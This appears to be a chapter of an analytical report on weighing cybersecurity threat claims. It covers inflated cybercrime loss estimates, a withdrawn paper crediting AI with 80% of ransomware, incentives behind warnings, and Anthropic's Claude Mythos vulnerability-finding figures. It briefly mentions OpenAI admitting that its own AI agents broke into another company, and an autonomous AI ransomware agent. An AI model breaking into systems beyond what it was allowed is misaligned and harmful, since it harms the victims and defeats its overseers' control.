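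McAfee repeated its $1 trillion estimate in 2011, then paid the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, for a new study. In 2013 CSIS criticised the earlier method and offered a range of $300 billion to $1 trillion. International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated* reported the correction but wrongly named CSIS as the author of the 2009 estimate. Further studies by McAfee and CSIS put the annual cost at $375–575 billion in 2014, about $600 billion in 2018 and more than $1 trillion in 2020. The 2020 figure doesn't show that the 2009 estimate was right, because it combined $945 billion in losses of many kinds with $145 billion in security spending, whereas the 2009 figure was mostly about stolen intellectual property.

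Symantec put the cost of cybercrime at $110 billion a year. Communications of the ACM's *Cybercrime* cited this figure and asked why Symantec's estimate and its rival's were almost a factor of ten apart. The two companies had asked different people about different things. Symantec surveyed consumers, and its 2011 estimate was $114 billion in direct costs, or $388 billion including victims' lost time.

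### How one answer becomes $10 billion

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, a 2011 paper by Microsoft computer scientists Florêncio and Herley, shows how one false answer can distort a loss estimate based on a consumer survey. If 1,000 people stand for a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times. One person who falsely reports losing $50,000 therefore adds $50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion to the national total.

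Other people's mistakes are unlikely to cancel that out, because no one can report a loss below zero. A victim who lost $500 and reports zero lowers the estimated total by only $100 million, so it would take 100 such people to offset the one false report. The "sex" in the title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages must be the same. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim 100 partners or more.

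Losses are also concentrated among a few victims. Among complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center passed to the police, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. Florêncio and Herley calculate that, with this gap and a standard model of unequal distributions, the top 1% of victims would account for about 78% of the losses. They use the ratio of mean to median as a quick test of a survey. The ratio was nearly ten for the complaints, compared with about four for American household wealth, which is already unequal enough that surveys need an extra sample of the very rich.

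A survey of 1,000 people also includes few victims if the crime is rare. If it affects 2% of people, the sample will include about 20 victims, and if their losses are as unequal as American wealth, about half of the estimated loss will come from one person. False reports can make up a large share of the cases too. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% falsely claim to be, half of the reported cases are false.

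In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft, analysts threw out two of nearly 5,000 responses because they looked wrong. Keeping those two would have raised the estimate of losses from $15.6 billion to $52.9 billion. The commission estimated losses of $47 billion from its previous survey and $54 billion from its next one. Those surveys may have kept a few similar answers, but identity theft may also have really dipped in between.

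A survey of a rare, expensive crime will usually come out too low if everyone answers truthfully, so Florêncio and Herley go too far when they write that the bias is always upward. Suppose 20,000 people in a population of 200 million each lose $50,000, for a true total of $1 billion. A survey of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing all the victims and estimating no losses. If it includes one victim, its estimate is $10 billion. The average over many surveys is correct, but hardly any single survey is close. False answers push estimates up, and publicity favors high ones, since a company that happens to get $10 billion has a more newsworthy result to announce.

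### Why the real losses could be larger

Actual losses could still be large even though the $1 trillion estimate is bad. Companies often don't know that somebody has copied their data, and those that do know may keep quiet for fear of losing customers. Nick Akerman, a lawyer who contributed to McAfee's report, told ProPublica that the problem was enormous and that he thought nobody could put a dollar figure on it.

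Better data exist for narrower questions. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre for 2024. Only about $12.5 million of that was for ransomware, which is far too low, since one American company, Change Healthcare, paid a $22 million ransom that year. The FBI's ransomware figure leaves out lost business, and many victims never file a complaint. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, traced about $814 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024, roughly 65 times the FBI's figure. Its count covers more countries and doesn't depend on victims' memory or honesty, but it misses payments to addresses that nobody has linked to a gang. It also leaves out the cost of disruption, which can be much larger than the ransom.

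CSIS has become more cautious about totals. Its *Who Pays?*, published in 2026, calls the costs of cyberattacks "difficult to estimate" and instead gives individual ransoms, such as the $15 million that the casino operator Caesars paid in 2023 and the $19 million that a large law firm paid in 2026. These costs are known, but they are not a sound basis for estimating a total, because the payments that become public are probably not typical.

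### Eighty per cent of which attacks?

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a company that sells cyber risk management, published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminals. Its summary restated this as a claim that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. By September, a trade journalist was describing the attacks as "powered by artificial intelligence" (Sivesind, 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI*).

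Siegel and colleagues classified gangs by whether they used AI, and then counted every attack by an AI-enabled gang as an AI attack. They did not examine the 2,811 attacks themselves for signs of AI. If a gang with 815 attacks that year had once used a chatbot to polish an email, all 815 could count as AI attacks.

The evidence about the gangs is also thin. For Akira, with 314 attacks in 2024, the paper's source is a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025. The paper attributes LockBit's habit of striking at night and on holidays to AI models, but attackers can choose those times without AI. It also lists WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks. Both spread automatically, but worms were already doing that without AI in the 1980s.

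The denominator, 2,811, is exactly the number of attacks in 2024 by ten "AI associated" gangs listed in another table in the paper. The 2,272 attacks are those of eight of the ten, leaving out Play and Medusa. The 80% is therefore the eight gangs' share of attacks by ten gangs chosen for the paper, and it excludes attacks by any other gang. Trackers of gangs' own websites listed more than 5,000 victims in 2024, which would bring the eight gangs' share below half, even if all eight used AI.

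The percentage depends almost entirely on which gangs count:

| Gangs counted as using AI | Attacks in 2024 | Share of the 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |
| The paper's eight "AI-enabled" gangs | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| All ten gangs in its "AI associated" table | 2,811 | 100% |

FunkSec has its own row because it is the only one of the ten for which Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* accepts that AI probably helped write the ransomware. Even the 2.6% figure depends on assuming that AI mattered in all of FunkSec's attacks.

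The paper had been out for about six months before security researchers harshly criticised it. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, called it "almost complete nonsense" and said that he monitored many of the gangs and that they were not using AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted WannaCry, said the authors never explained how they decided that a gang used AI. He also said that several of the groups they named had disbanded before 2023. That is a fair criticism of the paper's examples, which include the defunct gangs Maze and Conti, but neither is among the ten gangs behind the 80%.

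MIT Sloan took the paper down in the autumn of 2025. It also removed the figure from Church's article *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, where an editor's note says the paper "is being updated following recent reviews". Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it and that companies could prepare now. These points are reasonable, but they don't support the figure in the paper's subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

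To measure the share of attacks that use AI properly, investigators would start with a random sample and sort it into attacks with evidence of AI, attacks where they could rule it out, and attacks where they couldn't tell. The last group would probably be large, because code written with a chatbot can look the same as code written without one. For example, if a hypothetical sample of 200 attacks had evidence of AI in 20, ruled it out in 40, and left 140 unclear, the share using AI could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

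Other researchers at the same MIT centre used a stricter standard that year. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025) describes a study of more than 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents from 2023 to 2025. That count is a minimum, since most uses of AI leave nothing to document. The sceptics' position is also dated. According to SoftwareSeni's *AI-powered cybersecurity and the offence-defence arms race*, the security company Sysdig disclosed a ransomware operation in July 2026 in which an AI agent recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds without human help. Autonomous ransomware therefore exists, but we can't infer from one case how common it is.

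### Five checks, tried on a newer number

The two cases justify five checks on any headline number. A good number to try them on comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The study reports that the share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

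1. Find the first source. Some of the study's results also appear in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, so a reader who meets the same result in both places has one piece of evidence, not two.
2. Find the denominator. It is banned accounts about which Anthropic knew enough to describe their methods. Everybody in it used AI, so the study cannot show what share of all attacks involve AI. Nor can a rising percentage within the sample show that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which Guru and colleagues also assert.
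3. Read the definition. "Medium risk" is a band on Anthropic's own scale, which adds up points for the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. It measures how worrying the misuse is, not whether an attack succeeded.
4. Look for the largest responses. Each account counts once, so no single answer can dominate as it can in a survey of losses. But the study uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, and one group with 20 accounts would count 20 times.
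5. Ask who paid. Anthropic did the study itself, on its own product, with its own scoring rules. It also published how it chose the accounts and conceded that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The narrower findings are more reliable because they describe only what people caught misusing one company's model asked it to do, and require no extrapolation. In this sample, 560 of the 832 accounts (67%) used Claude to help develop malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

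## Weighing what the speaker stands to gain or lose

Whoever pays for a warning usually has an interest in it, as McAfee did in its $1 trillion estimate. But most people who know enough about computer attacks to warn of them work for a government, a security company or an AI developer, so a reader who dismissed every interested speaker would have few left to listen to. Speakers can also have an interest in staying quiet. A lab that gains publicity from a frightening test result may lose months of sales while it adds the safeguards that the result requires.

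### Budgets, sales and secrecy

In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) argued that the people warning of cyber catastrophe often stood to gain from the response. Their economic explanation is that taxpayers don't organise against a new security programme because it may cost each of them only a few dollars, while the contractors who win the work and the politicians whose districts get the jobs gain enough to organise in support of it.

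Their main historical example is the Cold War. In 1956 Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in bombers. When he cut funding for a new bomber, the B-70, members of Congress said he had put the country's survival at risk. The B-70 programme had about 2,000 suppliers, and 70 of the 96 senators had a major part of it in their states. In 1959 the Air Force's own chief of staff told the Senate that the United States was well ahead in bombers. Congress kept demanding the money, and just before the 1960 election the administration nearly doubled the B-70's budget.

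The missile dispute allows a cleaner comparison because two agencies with access to secret intelligence both estimated how many long-range missiles the Soviets had. The Air Force, which would get the money for more American missiles, thought they had between 500 and 1,000. The CIA, which would not get that money, estimated 50. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviets had fewer than 100.

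Brito and Watkins saw a similar contest developing over cybersecurity. Communities in 18 states competed to host the military's new Cyber Command, and one Louisiana city began building an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat. Maryland won, and its governor's office predicted more than 21,000 jobs. But Brito and Watkins also call the command's work important, so the competition shows only that many people wanted the money.

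Secrecy makes a self-interested claim harder to rebut, because a critic without a security clearance can't answer an official who says the classified evidence is overwhelming. In their 2010 bestseller *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake wrote that foreign hackers had planted "logic bombs", programs that an attacker can trigger later, throughout the American power grid. Brito and Watkins found no evidence in the book that a reader could check. Two of the book's other examples could be checked, and both were wrong. Clarke and Knake partly blamed a computer worm for the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, although an official inquiry had ruled out malicious software. They also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil that three investigations traced to dirty insulators.

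Journalists can make an official claim look independently confirmed, so that an audience might count two sources where there is only one. On September 8, 2002, the New York Times, relying on unnamed Bush administration officials, reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television the same morning. In April 2009, the Wall Street Journal, also relying on unnamed officials, reported that Chinese and Russian spies had penetrated the power grid. Three months later, the chair of a congressional subcommittee cited that article at a hearing.

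*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepted much of this. It agreed that officials classified too much and that large contractors often cared more about revenue than about solving problems. But researchers had been discussing those problems long before the contractors arrived, and a problem can be real even if someone wants to profit from it.

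The two sides also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Officials often said that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared this to strangers trying doorknobs. Princeton CITP answered that if people try your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. That is true, but every computer on the internet is probed like this, so the count can't show whether a power station is in more danger than a bakery's website.

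Brito and Watkins had themselves called the risks "real and pressing", so the dispute was about the burden of proof. They wanted public evidence before Congress regulated private networks. Princeton CITP would have relied more on experts, as governments do when they assess the threat from foreign spies. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon spent years inside American infrastructure, which gives Princeton's view some support. Those intrusions are too recent to confirm what the Wall Street Journal's sources said in 2009, but they show that a claim can lack public evidence and still be roughly right.

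### Forty missing caveats

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, explains how the Bush administration persuaded most Americans that Iraq was an urgent threat, although people inside and outside the government already had the information to refute nearly all of its claims. He gives four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution:

- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
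- The speaker assumes the worst on several questions that have little to do with one another.
- The speaker accepts weak evidence for the threat but demands strong evidence against it.
- The argument is circular. Officials used Iraq's hostile intentions as evidence that it had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of its intentions.

Outsiders don't need secret information to check whether a speaker keeps making worst-case claims. The administration made four main ones: that Saddam Hussein could not be deterred, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he would soon have nuclear weapons and that he already had chemical and biological ones. If an honest analyst is as likely to guess too high as too low on each question, and the errors are independent, all four guesses will be too high only one time in 16. The errors here were probably not independent, since Iraqi defectors supplied some of the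 evidence for more than one claim, but a speaker whose errors are all in the same direction still deserves suspicion.

The administration's greatest advantage was being able to decide which intelligence to publish. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, it released part of an intelligence estimate but withheld 40 caveats and dissents. In one, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes were not for nuclear weapons. The public could not read the dissents until July 2003, four months after the invasion.

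Critics also struggled to be heard. Kaufmann cites a study of 393 sources quoted on network television news over two weeks in early 2003. More than half were US officials. Only 4%, about 16 people, were Americans expressing scepticism, and only half of those belonged to an advocacy or expert organisation. Opposition politicians feared looking weak, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 had made the public more ready to believe in new dangers.

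Kaufmann warns against predicting the future from one case, and scholars still disagree about the Iraq case. He and Krebs debated its causes in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005). *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither the president's powers nor public fear explains why the threat inflation worked. The withheld dissents are the most useful part of the case for judging AI claims, because a lab also chooses which of its test results to publish. But outsiders can test a released AI model themselves, whereas few people could inspect a weapons site in Iraq.

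### Nobody pays for too much caution

Threat inflation doesn't require anybody to profit. Quiggin considered whether consultants had created the Y2K scare to win business and decided that this explained little. Consultants took advantage of the worry, but it was already well developed, and they did not lobby much for the government programmes. He thought the way organisations assign blame explained the scare better.

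Suppose a repair would cost a company $1 million, and skipping it would leave a 1% chance of a failure that costs $20 million. The expected loss from skipping it is $200,000, so the company should leave the system alone. But the manager who decides is spending the company's money. If they skip the repair and the system fails, they may lose their job and the company may lose a lawsuit, whereas if they pay for it and nothing happens, they can say the repair worked. Almost any manager in that position will recommend the repair and sincerely describe the danger as serious.

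Quiggin thinks lawsuits made this worse in English-speaking countries, because juries have little sympathy for a company that knowingly ignored a small risk. A sceptic about Y2K stood to save other people money if right, and to take much of the blame personally if wrong. He therefore suggests giving somebody the official job of arguing against the consensus, like the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II abolished that office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined. Quiggin takes this as a sign that the office had been having an effect, although he doubts that a similar one would have prevented the overspending on Y2K.

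The same asymmetry probably affects government officials who hear warnings about AI, since nobody is likely to hold a hearing on why an agency prepared for an attack that never came. It affects AI companies less, because a safety team that delays a product without good reason costs the company revenue, and its colleagues will notice.

### Reasons to say too little

AI companies have several reasons to understate a danger. One is that, under their own safety frameworks, a test result that crosses a threshold obliges them to add costly safeguards. They also design many of the tests and judge the results. A company can get a convenient answer without lying, because a tester who stops after a few failed attempts is less likely to discover what the model can do. OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra shows that companies don't always stay quiet to avoid such costs.

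Liability also discourages candour. If a company writes that its model can help criminals and a criminal then uses the model, the victim's lawyer will quote the document. The same legal system can lead one company to exaggerate a risk and another to refuse to discuss it. Fear of lawsuits made buyers overspend on Y2K, and it also made suppliers send their customers letters that guaranteed nothing.

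Then there is embarrassment. An AI lab that reports an attack by its own agents has to admit that it failed to control them.

A warning can also help competitors. If a lab reports that its model can find serious flaws in every major operating system, its rivals learn that this is possible and that they may be behind.

### A model of warnings that help a rival

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) works out the consequences of that last problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. The model has two players. Lab A has run a safety test and may have found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is far advanced. If it found a danger, it can warn the public or stay silent. Lab B sees only whether Lab A gave a warning, then keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. Outside defenders automatically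 use any warning to reduce the danger.

In Ding's worked example, B loses 3 units by speeding up, plus another 3 in added accident risk if the danger is real. B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing if A is not. After a warning, B therefore speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced, because at 60% the expected gain (10 × 0.6 = 6) equals the total loss. Dangerous results are more common at advanced labs, and 70% of the labs that find a danger are advanced.

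A gains 4 units from warning but loses between 0 and 12 units preparing the report, with every amount in that range equally likely. If B then speeds up, A loses another 3 units if A is advanced and 1 if it isn't, because an advanced lab has a bigger lead to lose.

B cannot settle on either always or never speeding up after a warning. If B never sped up, both kinds of lab would warn whenever the report cost less than 4, which is a third of the time. The chance that a lab giving a warning was advanced would then be 70%, and B would want to speed up. If B always sped up, advanced labs would warn only when the report cost less than 1, and the others when it cost less than 3. That chance would fall to about 44%, and B would want to stay at its planned pace. In equilibrium, B speeds up after about 61% of warnings. Advanced labs, whose progress is the most alarming, are then more likely than the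 others to stay silent when they find a danger. They warn in 18% of such cases and the others in 28%, which makes the chance that a lab giving a warning is advanced exactly 60%.

Ding then changes the rules in two separate ways. In the middle column below, the reward for a warning rises from 4 to 7. In the last column, it stays at 4, but labs can report to defenders in confidence for a slightly smaller reward.

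| | Reward of 4 | Reward of 7 | Reward of 4, with a confidential option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn publicly after finding a danger | 18% | 33% | 21% |
| Other labs that warn publicly after finding a danger | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a lab giving a public warning is advanced | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance that B speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

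The changes in accident risk are small compared with the starting risk of 3.6%, but the larger reward makes the world more dangerous. It leads more labs to give warnings, all of them true, and the risk rises because the rival always races. Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk when A's only gain from a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. That result can fail if A also gains publicity or a subsidy. Unlike the usual objection to publicity-seeking, this one applies even to a perfectly honest lab.

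The results depend on strong assumptions, including that there is only one rival and it can still catch up. If A's lead were too large to close, a warning would discourage B instead. B can also only infer A's progress from the warning, whereas Anthropic published test scores when it announced Mythos. Most importantly, a lab in the model can't give a false warning, so the model can explain understatement but not exaggeration.

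There is little evidence yet of rivals reacting this way. Ding notes that OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, which shows that labs respond to news of one another's progress. But the rumours were not a safety warning. Soon after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI gave more security professionals access to its own models, but it had begun that programme in February. Public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

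### Labs, contractors, agencies and critics in 2026

The main speakers in this year's disputes have reasons to lean both ways.

| Speaker | Reasons to make the danger sound larger | Reasons to make it sound smaller |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Publicity, investors, rules that burden newcomers | Costly safeguards, liability, embarrassment, help to rivals |
| Security contractors | Sales of protection | Doubts about protection they have already sold |
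| Government agencies | Budgets, new powers, fear of blame for a missed attack | Blame for weak defences |
| Outside evaluators | Attention, funding | Continued access to the labs' models |
| Critics of the labs | Support for stricter rules | A reputation for scepticism, competing products, dislike of regulation |

Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competing company, which gave its own warning about Astra four months later. He could still be right, because a warning that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking also advertises the model. Anthropic's best answer is that it gave up sales by withholding Mythos, which a company with an ordinary model would have less reason to do. But by June it was selling Fable 5, with safeguards, to the general public. Withholding Mythos would also have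 lost Anthropic few sales if the model wasn't ready for general release anyway, and outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether it was ready.

The other common charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, often by putting new competitors at a disadvantage. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing of the most advanced models, and to let the government block dangerous training. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Sacks had been making related arguments since September. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)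 reports his argument that labs don't need the government's permission to slow down.

Some people who want regulation also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei answers that the rules would bind his own company too. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that he proposed five kinds of regulation for all companies building the most advanced models, and said that Anthropic had already adopted some of the measures voluntarily. He wrote that Anthropic's founders had hoped to reduce the risk from everyone's models, not just their own. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to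 say hello, because they move so much more slowly than AI.

Sacks is right that a lab can slow down by itself. OpenAI did so in August, when it halted one stage of training for two weeks. But a short halt doesn't show that a company could stop for six months while its rivals carried on, and a law could make them all stop together. A better way to test the accusation of regulatory capture is to look at who would pay for each rule. If a safety assessment costs $10 million, it takes half the revenue of a company that earns $20 million a year but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. A rule that covers only frontier companies spares most small firms, which weakens the accusation, but the accusation keeps some force because the rule would still burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

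Security contractors have a simpler interest, which is selling their services. Brito and Watkins gave the example of Mike McConnell, a former director of the National Security Agency who was a vice president of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he warned in 2010 that the United States was losing a cyberwar. Booz Allen still issues warnings, but with better evidence. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), it had 18 American and Chinese AI models attack a realistic company network and scored them from the network's own logs. Seventeen got into the network, but only one could carry out every stage of an attack.

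Booz Allen concludes that the United States must "move now" to achieve superiority in cyberspace, using AI for both attack and defence. That would presumably mean more work for companies like Booz Allen. The results from testing 18 models don't depend on the company's sales plans, and another team could try to reproduce those results. The recommendation has much weaker support, because the test can't show how much the government should spend, or whether faster software repairs would do more good than new weapons.

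The incentives of public agencies and independent evaluators are harder to classify. An agency that finds a serious danger may get a larger budget, but it may also have to explain why it left its own systems exposed. Evaluators may soften their wording so that labs keep inviting outsiders in. The Hugging Face investigators admitted feeling this pressure.

Sceptics deserve the same scrutiny. Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and were arguing against new regulation. Quiggin had publicly doubted the Y2K danger in 1999, so he had a reputation to defend. Sacks advises a president who has said that AI needs no regulation. Interests alone don't refute a claim, whether it comes from a sceptic or from someone warning of a threat.

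### How much an interest should count

The likelihood ratio shows what an interest does to a claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's new model is a large advance. The lab then announces that it is. There was a 90% chance of such an announcement if the claim is true. Because the lab likes publicity, there was also a 50% chance of one if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and the new probability is

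(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 31%

The announcement has told the reader something, but not much. Changing the lab's readiness to make a false announcement gives these results:

| Chance of the announcement if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |

A motive to exaggerate doesn't by itself refute a claim. A strong motive can make the announcement worthless as evidence, as in the last row, but that only returns the probability to the original 20%. It would fall below 20% only if the lab were more likely to announce a large advance when it didn't have one than when it did.

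The same method applies to sceptics' statements. Suppose a rival's chief executive dismisses the announcement, and the chance of that dismissal was 90% if the model is ordinary and 60% if it is a large advance. The reader's probability of a large advance should then fall from 31% to 23%. It should not change again when other people repeat the dismissal or newspapers repeat the lab's announcement. A reader who mistook a newspaper's summary for a second, independent announcement would wrongly raise the probability from 31% to 45%.

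Statements against the speaker's interest are much stronger evidence than statements that serve it. In July, OpenAI confessed that its own AI agents had broken into another company. A company would hardly ever make such a confession falsely. If the chance of a confession were 50% when the break-in had happened and 1% when it hadn't, the likelihood ratio would be 50, and a reader who first thought the break-in 20% likely would then think it 93% likely.

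Labs rarely have a reason to make damaging admissions, so a reader usually needs evidence from somebody else. Suppose outsiders test the new model and get a result that is eight times as likely if the model is a large advance as if it isn't. A reader can combine this with the announcement by converting the 31% into odds of 0.45 to 1 and multiplying by 8, which gives odds of 3.6 to 1, or about 78%. The ratio of 8 assumes that the testers chose their own tasks and would have published a disappointing result. If the lab picked the tasks and could block publication, the ratio might be only 2, which would give about 47%.

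## Breaking a capability claim into parts: Claude Mythos

In its April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that such skills could make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive". The first statement combines two claims, one about finding flaws and one about exploiting them. The second is a forecast of harm, which also depends on whether a model can attack a whole network and whether it can succeed against active defenders. A government institute, competitors, researchers and software maintainers have tested what Anthropic announced. Some concluded that the danger was real and others that it was mostly marketing, often because they had tested different things.

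| Proposition | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos finds thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws | Held, although Claude rated too many flaws as serious |
| It finds far more than earlier models would for the same money | Unclear |
| It builds exploits much better than earlier models | Held |
| It can attack a whole network by itself | Held for small, undefended, simulated networks |
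| It can beat active defenders | Open, because the main tests had no defenders |
| Models like it will cause widespread harm | Too early to judge |

### Finding flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own team searched for software flaws. The team put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. The model rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the most promising, and ran the program to test for suspected flaws. Another copy filtered out trivial findings. Most of the flaws the team describes involve memory, partly because these are easy to confirm. A checking tool detects when a program reads or writes memory where it shouldn't, so confirming a flaw doesn't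 depend on the model's judgment.

One example is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, with the number 65,535 meaning "no slice". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them. The slices are numbered from zero, so the last one is slice 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty entry as part of that slice and writes outside the memory it should be using. Automated tools had run the relevant line of code five million times without catching the problem. Even so, Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

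They also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000.

### From 198 reviews to "thousands"

Anthropic could describe only a few flaws in April because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. For the rest, it relied on a sample of 198 of the model's reports. Security contractors reviewed these and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws rested on just those 198 reviews.

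That is correct, and Anthropic had disclosed it. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain how severe the unreviewed flaws were, but they expected over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones "if these results hold". In the main announcement, which far more people read, Anthropic left out this condition and wrote that the model had "already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities".

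A random sample of 198 would be large enough for such an estimate, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But Anthropic's practice was to send its reviewers the most severe findings first, so the 198 may not have represented the rest.

Anthropic published the results of a larger check on May 22. By then Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity. If the same share holds for all 6,202, about 3,870 are of high or critical severity, which is consistent with the claim of "thousands."

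Agreement on severity was strong in April but not in May, even though the May standard was in one way easier to meet. A flaw that the model rated high and the reviewer rated critical counted as a disagreement in April but as a confirmation in May.

Maintainers judged Claude's findings more harshly than the reviewers did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had called 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the ratings came from Anthropic's public ledger. If maintainers rarely raised a rating, they confirmed about 56% of those Claude had called serious (51.3 ÷ 91.5). At that rate, about 3,150 of the original 6,202 findings would be serious, after removing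 the 9.4% that weren't real flaws.

By November 2, the disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026) showed these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

These figures cover all Claude models, so they don't measure Mythos alone. The 94.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review.

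The number of fixes is more reliable, because a maintainer judged each flaw worth repairing. It is low partly because repairs take time, so the other 4,458 reports weren't necessarily worthless. Anthropic's records were also inconsistent when Garrity checked them about five months after the launch, with 421 fixes counted on the dashboard and 202 listed in the ledger behind it.

### A better model or a bigger budget

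Finding thousands of real flaws does not show that Mythos Preview was better at finding them than earlier models. Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations publicly recorded, and the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners and other participants up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort, so more searching could explain some of the rise.

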